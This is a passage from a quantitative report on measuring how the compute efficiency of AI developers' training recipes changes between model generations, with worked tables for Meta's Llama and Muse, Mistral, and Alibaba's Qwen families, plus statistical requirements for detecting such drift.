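Liu and colleagues found that data mattered more than architecture. After they corrected for the tendency of noisy results to look large, three popular architectural choices were associated with gains of only 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points. Models with more than 20–25% code in their training data did better on HumanEval and worse on language benchmarks, and 15–25% seemed to be the best compromise. They then trained models with 460 million parameters on different mixtures, and the results largely confirmed the pattern, though each run used only 10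 billion tokens.

If a developer raises the share of code in its training data from 10% to 30% between generations, its compute multiplier may rise for coding and fall for language. This drift would only reflect a trade of one ability for the other. The developer can't repeat that change many times, so it would be a mistake to extrapolate the coding gain to the next generation.

An outsider can sometimes detect such a change without the developer's help. Liu and colleagues prompted each model with only the marker that begins a document, had it write 5,000 to 10,000 texts, and sorted the texts by type. The share of web-like text correlated at 0.92 with the documented share of web data. Microsoft's Phi models produced many question words, which suggests training on question-and-answer material. Such training could partly explain Microsoft's 60.5×.

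### Base models vary less

The errors on MMLU also give a rough idea of how much base models vary. For a mid-range model, an error of 3.97 points is about 0.21 logits after adjusting for guessing. If the errors are normally distributed, the 90th and 10th percentiles would differ by about 3× in compute at Llama 2's slope on MMLU and 7× at a slope of 0.789, both far below 41×.

These figures are optimistic. Models of one generation often share a token count, so the decision trees may partly use it to identify the generation and predict a model's score from the scores of others in that generation. A log-linear formula had an average error of 8.39 points, though some of that error arises because the formula can't fit the S-shaped relation between scores and compute.

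Ruan and colleagues found a fit of more than 90% within each generation, which gives another estimate. For three models spaced like Llama 2's, a 90% fit implies a standard deviation of about 1.8× in compute, after allowing for how easily a line fits three points, and a corresponding gap of about 4×. Their capability measure combines several benchmarks, so a single benchmark would probably show more scatter.

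A gap of 5× to 10× is therefore a reasonable working assumption for base models tested under the same conditions. The 41× figure is more appropriate for a mix of released models.

### A regression that tests for drift

To measure drift directly, the regression needs a term for each combination of developer and period:

logit(score) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + δ_t + ν_j + η_jt + ε_i

The new term η_jt is the amount by which developer j is above or below its usual level in period t, after allowing for the progress of the whole field. The developer's total drift between periods 1 and 2 is

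M = 10^{[(δ₂ − δ₁) + (η_j2 − η_j1)] / β}

Suppose the field gains 0.3 logits and the developer gains another 0.2. At a slope of 0.789, the total drift is 4.3×, the product of a 2.4× gain shared across the field and a 1.8× gain specific to the developer.

If every η is zero, all developers moved with the field, and their individual histories add nothing to a forecast. An F-test can check this by comparing how much the new terms reduce the residual variation with the reduction expected by chance.

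A forecaster also needs the typical size of the changes in η. They can estimate this by treating the η terms as random draws from a common distribution and fitting its standard deviation along with the other parameters. This also pulls estimates based on very few models towards the field's trend, so that one exceptional model doesn't count as a breakthrough.

Mertens and colleagues used 13 groups of developers and three periods, so the full test would add 24 terms. The ten main developers have 122 models across 30 combinations of developer and period, an average of about four each, and the models are unevenly distributed. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have none in the lower half of models ranked by compute.

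A dataset that could support the test would need:

- **The generation of each base model in place of the upload date.** A Llama 2 variant from 2025 should count as Llama 2.
- **At least two separately pre-trained models in most generations.** With only one, nothing distinguishes a better recipe from a lucky model.
- **Overlapping compute between generations.** Otherwise the estimated drift depends heavily on the slope.
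- **One method of counting compute and one set of test conditions throughout.**

Sloth already has much of this structure. The difference between its intercepts for Llama 2 and Llama 3, for example, measures drift, although Maia Polo and colleagues didn't study how the intercepts change from one generation to the next.

Their results also suggest that drift will be easiest to see in reasoning, which in their analysis includes mathematics and MMLU-Pro, because reasoning was more sensitive to factors specific to each generation. Performance on common-sense and basic science questions depended strongly on model size and data. On some benchmarks, a version with the same intercept for every generation predicted about as well as the full version, so differences in efficiency there must be small or hard to measure.

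### How many models it takes

Suppose an outsider compares the average efficiency of n models from each of two generations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drift of M at the usual 5% significance level, the outsider needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / (log₁₀ M)²

where s is the standard deviation of efficiency between models, in powers of ten of compute. The 1.96 sets the significance level and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. A 90–10 gap of 41× gives s = log₁₀ 41 / 2.56, or 0.63. For a drift of 3×, log₁₀ M is 0.477, so n is about 28 models per generation.

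| Gap between 90th and 10th percentile | Models per generation to detect 2× | To detect 3× | To detect 10× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 186× (MATH Level 5) | 136 | 55 | 13 |
| 41× (MMLU-Pro) | 69 | 28 | 7 |
| 10× | 27 | 11 | 3 |
| 5× | 13 | 6 | 2 |

The smallest numbers in the table are slightly too low, because an outsider with only a few models also has to use those models to estimate the scatter. Adding one or two models to each of these numbers is a sensible correction.

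No open developer releases 28 separately pre-trained models in a generation. With three models in each generation and a gap of 41×, the 95% range extends tenfold in either direction, so a measured drift of 3× would be compatible with a true drift anywhere from 0.3× to 30×. An outsider would have an 80% chance of detecting drift only if the true drift were nearly 30×.

Base models make this easier, but with a gap of 5× to 10×, the outsider still needs 6 to 11 models per generation, more than the usual three to five. Testing on several benchmarks can reduce the noise in each model's score, but it can't make up for having too few models.

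Fine-tuned variants look like an easy way to increase the sample. The leaderboard received 197 variants of Llama 3 8B between January and March 2025 alone, according to Zhang and colleagues. But these all inherit the strengths and weaknesses of one pre-training run. If a share ρ of the variance between models comes from the base model, m variants of that base are worth only

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models. With ρ at one half, the 197 variants are worth two. Treating them as 197 separate observations would make almost any difference between two base models look statistically significant.

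The calculation also assumes that the two generations used similar amounts of compute. If the new models used ten times as much and the true drift is 3×, uncertainty in the full-sample slope alone makes the drift estimate uncertain by a factor of five in either direction. Adding more models at the same two compute levels wouldn't reduce that uncertainty. The outsider would need old and new models with overlapping compute, or a better estimate of the slope.

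## Shifts between generations of Llama and Mistral

Meta released Llama 3 8B in April 2024. Training it took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, almost as much as the 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP used to train Llama 2 70B, Meta's largest model from nine months earlier. Both are dense models, and Meta's model card for Llama 3 gives scores for both base models from the same internal test software. These similarities make the pair better for comparing training recipes than most pairs of released models.

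| Test | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 8B | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 69.7% | 66.6% | 0.9× |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 65.7% | 61.1% | 0.8× |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 85.3% | 78.6% | 0.6× |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 87.5% | 78.5% | 0.3× |

The multipliers use Llama 2's slope on each test, measured between its 7- and 70-billion-parameter models. The newer recipe used compute less efficiently than the old one on all four tests. The loss is largest on TriviaQA, which fits the earlier finding that factual recall depends mainly on a model's size, since Llama 3 8B has about one-ninth as many parameters as Llama 2 70B. The MMLU multiplier is 0.7× (range 0.5× to 0.8×) with the three standard slopes from Mertens and colleagues.

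Correcting for the 5.5-fold excess of compute from over-training Llama 3 8B raises the MMLU figure from 0.7× to 3.9×, or to only 1.6× with the original Chinchilla constants. If the two models are about level, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found, the corrected figure is nearer 6×. So Meta's recipe probably improved, by a factor between 1.5 and 6, and Meta used the improvement to make a model that is much cheaper to run.

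Comparing the finished versions of the same two models gives a much larger multiplier. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the chat version of Llama 2 70B scored 11.6% and the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B scored 30.0%, which is a multiplier of 37× at the middle slope. Much of it must come from post-training, because Llama 2's was poor and lowered the model's MMLU score from 69.7% to 52.9%. An outsider who had only the finished models would have inferred a large gain in Meta's pre-training efficiency, though the base models show none.

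### Llama 1 to Llama 3.1

Each time Meta released a new Llama generation, it also published scores for the previous one under the same test conditions, so the two can be compared directly. Scores published with different releases are not always comparable. For instance, Meta's Llama 2 paper reports an MMLU score of 68.9% for Llama 2 70B, while the Llama 3 card reports 69.7%.

The table below lists the base models relevant to measuring drift. The figures for the largest Llama 3.1 model come from Meta's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The Llama 4 figures come from *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent compilation of Meta's disclosures.

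| Model | Released | Active parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | FLOP | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | Feb 2023 | 13 | 1.0 | 7.8 × 10²² | 46.9% | – |
| LLaMA 65B | Feb 2023 | 65 | 1.4 | 5.5 × 10²³ | 63.4% | – |
| Llama 2 7B | Jul 2023 | 7 | 2 | 8.4 × 10²² | 45.3% | – |
| Llama 2 70B | Jul 2023 | 70 | 2 | 8.4 × 10²³ | 68.9% | – |
| Llama 3 8B | Apr 2024 | 8 | 15 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 66.6% | 36.2% |
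| Llama 3 70B | Apr 2024 | 70 | 15 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 79.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Jul 2024 | 8 | 15 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 66.7% | 37.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Jul 2024 | 70 | 15 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 79.3% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Jul 2024 | 405 | 15.6 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 85.2% | 61.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Apr 2025 | 17 | 40 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 79.6% | 58.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Apr 2025 | 17 | 22 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 85.5% | 62.9% |

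The next table turns these figures into drift. The brackets hold the range from the three standard slopes.

| Models compared | Multiplier as measured | Corrected for over-training | As measured, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B → Llama 2 70B | 1.5× (1.2–2.8) | 1.6× | 3.0× (1.6–14) |
| LLaMA 13B → Llama 2 7B | 0.7× (0.6–0.7) | 1.1× | 0.4× (0.2–0.5) |
| Llama 2 70B → Llama 3 8B | 0.7× (0.5–0.8) | 3.9× | 0.6× (0.4–0.8) |
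| Llama 3 70B → Llama 3.1 70B | 0.9× (0.8–0.9) | 0.9× | 0.6× (0.4–0.7) |
| Llama 3 8B → Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1× (1.1–1.3) | 1.1× | 1.7× (1.5–2.4) |
| Llama 3.1 70B → Llama 4 Scout | 2.7× (2.3–4.1) | – | 4.2× (3.3–7.4) |
| Llama 3.1 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | 9.2× (6.6–21) | – | 24× (15–77) |

The first three rows use MMLU, and the rest use MMLU-Pro. The early Llama models have a steeper slope on MMLU than any of the standard three, which pulls the first three multipliers closer to 1×. For example, the step from 65B to 70B is almost exactly 1× at the first generation's own slope.

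The yearly figures are not very reliable. The first two generations are less than five months apart, and Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are only three months apart, so converting to a yearly rate magnifies small errors. For example, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 0.9 percentage points on MMLU-Pro between Llama 3 and 3.1, which converts to 1.7× per year.

Measured compute efficiency barely changed up to Llama 3.1. Between February 2023 and July 2024, the compute behind Meta's largest model grew about 70-fold, which can account for nearly all of the improvement in its base models. Extending the old curve each time would have given good forecasts, but partly by luck, because the recipe was improving and a shift towards over-training happened to cancel the gain. If Meta had instead used the Llama 3 recipe for a balanced model, the forecast might have been too low.

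It is hard to say by how much, because the over-training correction gives inconsistent results. Llama 3 70B used 7.5 times the compute of Llama 2 70B. Comparing those two gives 0.7× before correction, the same as the matched pair, and 1.3× after it, while the 8-billion-parameter model gives a corrected figure of 3.9×. The gap in compute makes the 70B comparison very sensitive to the slope (its uncorrected range is 0.5× to 2.4×), so the two corrected estimates may not conflict. Or the correction formula may exaggerate how much compute is wasted when a small model trains on 15 trillion tokens, which is far beyond the range of the data behind the formula.

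These steps also give a rough idea of scatter. The two pairs that link Llama 1 to Llama 2 differ by a factor of 2.3 as measured and by 1.5 after correction. The two that link Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 differ by 1.3. These differences are far smaller than the 41-fold spread among released models, and also smaller than the 5- to 10-fold gap assumed earlier for base models, but four pairs are very little evidence. The Llama 3.1 pairs also may not be independent evidence, because Meta may have kept training the Llama 3 models instead of starting from scratch. Meta's model cards list about a tenth more chip-hours for the 3.1 versions, but those figures don't settle which it did.

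The table may also help explain the unusually low slope that Ho and colleagues found for Llama 3.1. On MMLU-Pro, the base models gain an ordinary 0.84 logits per tenfold increase in compute between 8 and 70 billion parameters, but only 0.45 between 70 and 405 billion. The 405-billion-parameter model may have been a poor use of compute, or the curve may flatten at that level.

### The jump to Llama 4

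Llama 4 breaks the pattern. On the Llama 3.1 curve, a model with Maverick's compute would score about 45% on MMLU-Pro. Maverick scored 62.9%.

The compute counts behind this look sound because they roughly match the reported chip-hours. By the 6ND rule, Llama 3.1 70B used 2.8 times as much compute as Maverick. It also used 2.9 times as many H100 chip-hours, with Meta listing 7.0 million for Llama 3.1 70B and *The Llama 4 Herd* giving 2.38 million for Maverick. For both models, the 6ND count corresponds to about a quarter of the chips' peak speed, so whatever the rule leaves out (attention, image processing, restarts) was probably a similar share each time. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* notes that the tokens are multimodal, so some of Maverick's compute went into images, which do little for a text benchmark. Its efficiency on text alone may therefore be higher still.

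A comparison at equal scores barely depends on the slope. Maverick beat Llama 3.1 405B on four of the five text benchmarks that Meta reported for the base models, covering knowledge, mathematics and code, using one-seventeenth of the compute. It lost only on TyDiQA, a multilingual test. The multiplier at that level of performance is therefore at least 17× on most of these tests, about double what the middle slope gives for the 70-billion-parameter comparison. The low slope, 0.467, gives 21×, which fits the flattening at the top of the Llama 3.1 curve.

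Scout beat Llama 3.1 70B on all five tests but lost to the 405B model on all five, so its multiplier must lie between 1.5× and 9×. The gap between Scout and Maverick is wide for two models of the same generation with the same number of active parameters, and Scout did worse despite using nearly twice the compute.

Two changes probably account for most of the jump in efficiency. One is Llama 4's switch from dense models to a mixture-of-experts design, which a developer can make only once. Maverick has 128 experts and 400 billion parameters in total, while Scout has 16 experts and 109 billion. Maverick has nearly as many parameters as the dense 405B model whose scores it matches, but it uses only about one in 24 of its parameters for each token. Published estimates of the gain from this design range from 2× to 20×, and the upper end would explain the whole jump.

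The other change is distillation. Meta trained a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, with 288 billion active parameters, to serve as a teacher, and was still training it when it released the other two. According to *The Llama 4 Herd*, Meta pre-trained Maverick on Behemoth's outputs as well as on the text itself. Even Maverick's base model is therefore distilled, so the procedure would normally exclude it.

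How much this matters depends on what one counts:

| Compute charged to Maverick | FLOP | Multiplier over Llama 3.1 405B at about equal scores |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training only | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 17× |
| Plus running Behemoth on all 22 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5× |
| Its own training plus all of Behemoth's, at 30 trillion tokens | 5.4 × 10²⁵ | 0.7× |

None of the three is quite right. Meta had to run Behemoth on much of this data anyway to train it, and designed the process so that the two models could share that work, so the second row overstates the extra compute. The last row counts all of the teacher's compute toward one student. But the 17× doesn't measure how much Meta had improved at pre-training, and Behemoth, which would have been the right model for that comparison, was never released.

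Llama 4's benchmark results are disputed. Meta advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public ranking in which users vote between pairs of answers, but the score came from an experimental chat version that differed from the released model. Critics also accused Meta of training on benchmark questions, which it denied. The drift estimates above don't use the LMArena score, but they do use base scores reported by Meta. Because the weights are public, outsiders can rerun those tests, and should do so before relying on a 9× or 17× figure.

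Independent tests of the finished models had mixed results. In Vals AI's *Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout evaluated on all benchmarks!* (2025), Maverick ranked fifth of 27 models on MMLU-Pro, so its strength there doesn't depend on Meta's test software. But its average across all of Vals AI's benchmarks was 67.0%, well behind DeepSeek V3's 74.7%. A multiplier based on MMLU-Pro may therefore make Llama 4 look better than it is overall.

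Llama 4's reputation as a weak generation comes from comparisons like that one, with competitors' models. Relative to Meta's own earlier curve, it was the strongest generation of the series. The models were distilled, used modest compute and were quite efficient, but they still weren't as good as the best available.

### Meta's own figure for Muse

A year later, Meta had reorganised its AI work under a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and replaced Llama with a family called Muse. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the new pre-training recipe reaches the same capabilities as Llama 4 Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute", and attributes the saving to nine months of work on architecture, optimisation and data. The two releases are almost exactly a year apart, so the claimed improvement in compute efficiency is more than 10× per year.

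Meta got this figure by training a series of small models with the new recipe, fitting a scaling law to them, and comparing the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. This method is in some ways better than anything an outsider can do, because Meta can train models for the purpose, count their compute exactly, and leave reinforcement learning out of the comparison.

Meta's announcement doesn't name the performance measure, and a gain in predicting text may not bring an equal gain on benchmarks. The multiplier comes from small models and may not hold for large ones. The biggest problem is that Meta doesn't explain how it counted Maverick's compute. If the count includes running Behemoth on all of Maverick's data, it is about 6.6 times Maverick's own training compute, and a tenfold saving on that total is only a 1.5-fold saving on the 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP used here. A new team also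 had good reason to choose a comparison that made the overhaul look worthwhile.

Outsiders couldn't check the figure at the time. *Life After Llama*, a news report on the release, lists the parameter count, architecture and training data as undisclosed. Meta released weights six months later, and its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active, but no token count. The weights are for a later version than the one behind the claim, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) shows. If Meta trained this version on 15 to 60 trillion tokens, the training compute was between 3.8 × 10²⁴ and 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 1.7 to 6.7 times Maverick's.

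Muse Spark Open uses about one in 19 of its parameters for each token, a slightly larger share than Maverick does, which suggests that the gain didn't come from a sparser design. If the tenfold claim is roughly right, better data and training account for more of this gain than they did of the Llama 4 jump.

The other Muse models don't help much. Muse Glimmer is an ordinary dense model of about 30 billion parameters, which would make its compute easy to count, but Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* describes it as distilled from Muse Spark. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduces a successor built on larger base models, but also gives no compute figure. It does compare Muse Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3. At the same score on tasks Meta had targeted in post-training, the newer model did better on tasks Meta hadn't targeted, which Meta attributes to the stronger base. Outsiders who have only the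 finished models should therefore prefer tests that the developer is unlikely to have trained for.

Taken at face value, Meta's record is roughly 1×, 0.7× and 1×, then between 3× and 17×, then more than 10×. With drift that uneven, any forecast based on the average of earlier steps would have failed. The drift would still be uneven if both of the late figures were three times too high, at least for Maverick. Its causes were partly visible from outside, since the large changes came with a new architecture, a teacher model and a new team. Fortune (2026) describes Meta's plan for Muse as a "scaling ladder", with each generation validating the last before Meta trains a larger one. If Meta keeps to that plan, Muse may drift more steadily than Llama did, but its record is too short to tell.

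### Mistral's missing token counts

Mistral, a French company, has released the weights of many of its models since 2023. The weights don't reveal how many tokens Mistral trained them on, and Mistral rarely discloses it. These are its main general-purpose releases up to December 2025:

| Model | Released | Parameters in billions (active) | Training tokens | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Sep 2023 | 7.3 | Undisclosed | Open |
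| Mixtral 8x7B | Dec 2023 | 46.7 (12.9) | Undisclosed | Open |
| Mistral Large | Feb 2024 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Closed |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Apr 2024 | 141 (39) | Undisclosed | Open |
| Mistral Large 2 | Jul 2024 | 123 | Undisclosed | Open for research |
| Mistral Small 3 | Jan 2025 | 24 | 8 trillion | Open |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Closed |
| Mistral Large 3 | Dec 2025 | 675 (41) | Undisclosed | Open |

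The only token count in the table comes from a press interview with Mistral's chief scientist and implies that Mistral Small 3 used about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In Vals AI's tests, its successor, Small 3.1, matched Llama 4 Scout with an average of 61.5%, though Scout used 3.5 times as much compute as Small 3. This suggests that Mistral was using compute efficiently at the time, but without an earlier Mistral model whose compute is known, it doesn't show whether that efficiency changed between generations.

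*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* includes MMLU-Pro scores for two instruction-tuned Mistral models tested under the same conditions. Mistral 7B scored 36.9%, and Mixtral 8x22B, released seven months later, scored 56.3%. The gain is 0.91 logits after adjusting for guessing. Mixtral has 5.3 times as many active parameters, so if Mistral trained both models on the same number of tokens, the compute efficiency multiplier is 2.7×, with a range of 1.3× to 17×.

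There is no good reason to assume that Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x22B were trained on the same number of tokens. A generous range for Mistral 7B is from 1 trillion tokens, which Meta used for its first 7-billion-parameter LLaMA in early 2023, to 8 trillion, four times what Meta used for Llama 2. For Mixtral 8x22B, a range from Llama 2's 2 trillion to Llama 3's 15 trillion seems fair, since Llama 3 was released the same month as Mixtral 8x22B.

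| Tokens for Mistral 7B | Tokens for Mixtral 8x22B | Increase in compute | Multiplier (range from three slopes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 trillion | 2 trillion | 1.3× | 11× (5–67) |
| Equal | Equal | 5.3× | 2.7× (1.3–17) |
| 1 trillion | 15 trillion | 80× | 0.2× (0.1–1.1) |

So Mistral's recipe may have become many times more efficient in those seven months, or several times less efficient. The extreme combinations are unlikely, especially the first, since developers seldom cut their data by three quarters. But even the less extreme ones allow for anything from no progress to a large improvement. Knowing Mixtral's token count alone would shrink the uncertainty from tokens from a factor of 60 to a factor of 8.

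Outsiders have long suspected that Mistral built Mixtral 8x7B, the smaller Mixtral model, from Mistral 7B's weights. If it did, the compute for 8x7B should include the compute used to train Mistral 7B, and that figure is missing too.

Training compute can sometimes be estimated from chip counts instead of token counts. Mistral has disclosed that it trained Mistral Large 3 on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, but not for how long. At 30–50% utilisation, a run of one to four months would use between 2.3 × 10²⁴ and 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training on 10 to 40 trillion tokens would use between 2.5 × 10²⁴ and 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The second range falls within the first, which supports the order of magnitude, but it still spans a factor of four.

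The training compute of its predecessor, Large 2, is even more uncertain. With 123 billion parameters and 2 to 15 trillion training tokens, Large 2 would have used between 1.5 × 10²⁴ and 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Large 3 could therefore have used nearly seven times as much compute as Large 2 or less than a quarter as much. This makes the drift uncertain by a factor of thirty, even before counting any uncertainty from benchmarks. The step from Large 2 to Large 3 also includes a change from a dense model to a mixture of experts.

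Mistral has disclosed more about its Ministral 3 models, which have 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters and were each trained on 1 to 3 trillion tokens. It made them by pruning Mistral Small 3.1 and distilling from larger models, so a drift estimate has to leave them out.

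## Shifts between generations of Qwen and DeepSeek

Alibaba and DeepSeek have usually published the token counts that Mistral withholds, so an outsider can calculate drift for most steps in both families. The scores in each comparison have to come from one developer's tests. DeepSeek reports 64.4% on MMLU-Pro for its V3 base model, while the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 59.8% for the same model, based on Alibaba's tests. Mixing the two would create a spurious drift of 1.8× at the middle slope. The estimates below therefore use each family's own developer's scores.

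### Qwen from 2023 to 2026

| Model | Released | Active parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | FLOP | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 72B | Nov 2023 | 72 | 3 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 77.4% | – |
| Qwen1.5 72B | Feb 2024 | 72 | 3 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 77.5% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | Jun 2024 | 72 | 7 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 84.2% | 55.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Sep 2024 | 32 | 18 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 83.3% | 55.1% |
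| Qwen2.5 72B | Sep 2024 | 72 | 18 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 86.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | Apr 2025 | 32 | 36 | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 83.6% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | Apr 2025 | 22 | 36 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 87.8% | 68.2% |
| Qwen3.5 397B-A17B | Feb 2026 | 17 | Undisclosed | – | 88.6% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Aug 2026 | 95 | Undisclosed | – | – | – |
| Qwen4-Max | Nov 2026 | 71 | Undisclosed | – | – | – |

All the models up to Qwen3 32B are dense, and the rest are mixture-of-experts models. The next table shows the drift on MMLU-Pro, with the range across the three standard slopes in brackets.

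| Models compared | Multiplier as measured | Corrected for over-training | As measured, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 72B → Qwen2 72B | 1.6× (1.1–3.8) | 1.9× | 3.7× (1.3–52) |
| Qwen2 72B → Qwen2.5 32B | 0.8× (0.8–0.8) | 1.7× | 0.5× (0.4–0.5) |
| Qwen2.5 72B → Qwen3 32B | 3.0× (2.3–6.0) | 6.8× | 6.3× (4.0–19) |
| Qwen2.5 72B → Qwen3 235B-A22B | 6.4× (4.4–16) | – | 21× (11–100) |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B → Qwen3.5, if 36 trillion tokens | 4.5× (3.2–11) | – | 6.6× (4.2–19) |
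| Qwen3 235B-A22B → Qwen3.5, if 72 trillion tokens | 2.3× (1.6–5.4) | – | 2.8× (1.8–8.1) |

Qwen2.5 is the exception. Its 32-billion-parameter model used slightly more compute than Qwen2 72B and scored slightly lower, so the multiplier hardly depends on the slope. As with Llama 3, over-training hides an improvement, since Alibaba got almost the same score from a model less than half the size.

Qwen3 was a much larger step. Alibaba improved its data and moved its open flagship to a mixture-of-experts design at the same time. The two effects can be separated because Alibaba trained the dense Qwen3 32B on the same 36 trillion tokens as the 235B mixture-of-experts model. Compute efficiency rose 3.0× from Qwen2.5 72B to Qwen3 32B, and another 2.1× from Qwen3 32B to the 235B model. Alibaba says its mixture-of-experts models match its dense models with a fifth of the active parameters, which would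 be a larger gain of 5× on equal data.

How much of the 6.4× gain comes from the mixture-of-experts design and how much from the new training recipe depends on which change one counts first. Alibaba's previous generation already included a closed mixture-of-experts model, Qwen2.5-Plus, with 37 billion active parameters and an MMLU-Pro score of 63.5%. If Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens, like the other models in that generation, the design was worth 4.0× then and the new recipe only 1.6×. Since Alibaba can't repeat the switch to mixture-of-experts, a forecaster should start from a gain between 1.6× and 3.0× rather than 6.4×.

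The multiplier depends even more on the choice of test than on the choice of pair. On MMLU, Qwen3 32B scored below Qwen2.5 72B, and the multiplier is 0.6× instead of 3.0×. For the 235B model, it is 2.6× instead of 6.4×. Qwen3 improved mainly on tests that need several steps of reasoning and much less on those that rely mostly on knowledge, which fits the earlier evidence that recall depends on a model's size.

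Qwen2.5's own slope widens the uncertainty further. On MMLU-Pro, the scores of its two larger models differ by only 0.38 logits per tenfold increase in compute. That is below the lowest standard slope and would raise the estimate from 6.4× to 29×. But two models are too few to establish a slope, and the three-point difference between their scores could easily be off by one or two points.

### Qwen3.5 and the missing token count

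For Qwen3.5, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* gives base scores for old and new models side by side but no token count. It says only that Alibaba trained on "a significantly larger scale of visual-text tokens" than for Qwen3. (Qwen3 235B-A22B scores 67.7% in this comparison, and the drift estimates use that figure.)

Even so, the recipe probably did become more efficient on this test. With 17 billion active parameters, the new model would have needed about 160 trillion tokens for its gain to come entirely from extra compute, or about 115 trillion at the steepest slope. Both figures are above the "tens of trillions" to which Alibaba says its training system scales.

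Qwen3.5 looks less impressive when tested on new text. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) measures how well base models compress recent writing, scientific papers and code, a task where training on benchmark questions helps little. Lower scores are better. The Qwen3 model with 4.0 billion parameters scores 7.15, and its 4.2-billion Qwen3.5 successor scores 6.98. At the next smaller size, both generations score 7.75.

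The Qwen3 models show how much scores rise with model size, so the score differences between generations can be converted into compute multipliers. If both generations were trained on the same number of tokens, the drift would be about 1.2× for the 4-billion-parameter pair, 0.9× for the 2-billion pair and 0.8× for the smallest pair. The drift would be lower if Qwen3.5 used more tokens. The flagship may have done better, since these models are tiny and Alibaba was also spreading their capacity over images and 82 more languages. Still, these results are a reason to doubt that the 4.5× drift on MMLU-Pro holds in general.

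### What Alibaba credits

Alibaba's explanations are mostly about data. It raised the token count from 3 trillion to 7 trillion for Qwen2. According to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), it also tried a 12-trillion-token set with a looser quality filter, but this brought no significant gain. This helps explain why Alibaba put so much work into filtering afterwards.

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists four changes behind the growth to 18 trillion tokens:

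- Qwen2 models scored the candidate text for quality, in place of a weaker filter.
- Alibaba added the training data of its specialised mathematics and coding models.
- Qwen2 72B and a mathematics version of it wrote synthetic text, which reward models then filtered.
- Alibaba cut back on e-commerce, social media and entertainment, which fill much of the web with repetitive text, and added more science and technology.

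For Qwen3, Alibaba went further in the same direction. It used a vision model to extract text from PDF documents and a language model to clean it up, which added trillions of tokens. It also used older Qwen models to generate trillions more as textbooks, questions and answers, and code. It trained Qwen3 on 30 trillion tokens of general data, then on about 5 trillion higher-quality tokens with more science, code and reasoning. The dense architecture barely changed, so the 3.0× gain between dense models comes almost entirely from data and training method.

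Some of this work used compute that the 6ND count leaves out. Generating a trillion tokens with a 72-billion-parameter model takes 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3% of what Qwen3 235B-A22B used. Filtering could take more compute, because the filter has to process all the data. Running a 7-billion-parameter model over 18 trillion tokens would take 7% of Qwen2.5 32B's training compute, and the 72-billion-parameter model would take 75%. Alibaba doesn't say which size it used. It could also divide that compute among seven open models, so the omission probably doesn't change the estimates much.

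### The flagships after Qwen3

Qwen3 is the last generation for which Alibaba disclosed everything needed to measure drift in compute efficiency. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* lists that model's parameter count, architecture and training data as undisclosed. Alibaba (2026) disclosed more about Qwen3.8-Max, announcing 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active, and promising the weights. It was the first model in the Max tier that anyone could download, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. But Alibaba still gave no token count, and *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) found no technical report for the model on the usual preprint server by November.

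Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 with closed weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships, though Max models usually had closed weights and Qwen3.8 was the exception. Alibaba did disclose the model's size. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* (Deutscher, 2026) reports 2.4 trillion parameters, with 71 billion active, plus 328 billion "N-gram" parameters that store precomputed results and add little arithmetic.

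If both models were trained on 36 trillion tokens, Qwen3.8-Max would have used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Qwen4-Max 1.5 × 10²⁵. But if each model's token count could be anywhere from 36 to 100 trillion, Qwen4-Max used between 0.3 and 2.1 times as much compute as Qwen3.8-Max. The uncertainty in token counts alone therefore makes the drift uncertain by a factor of nearly eight.

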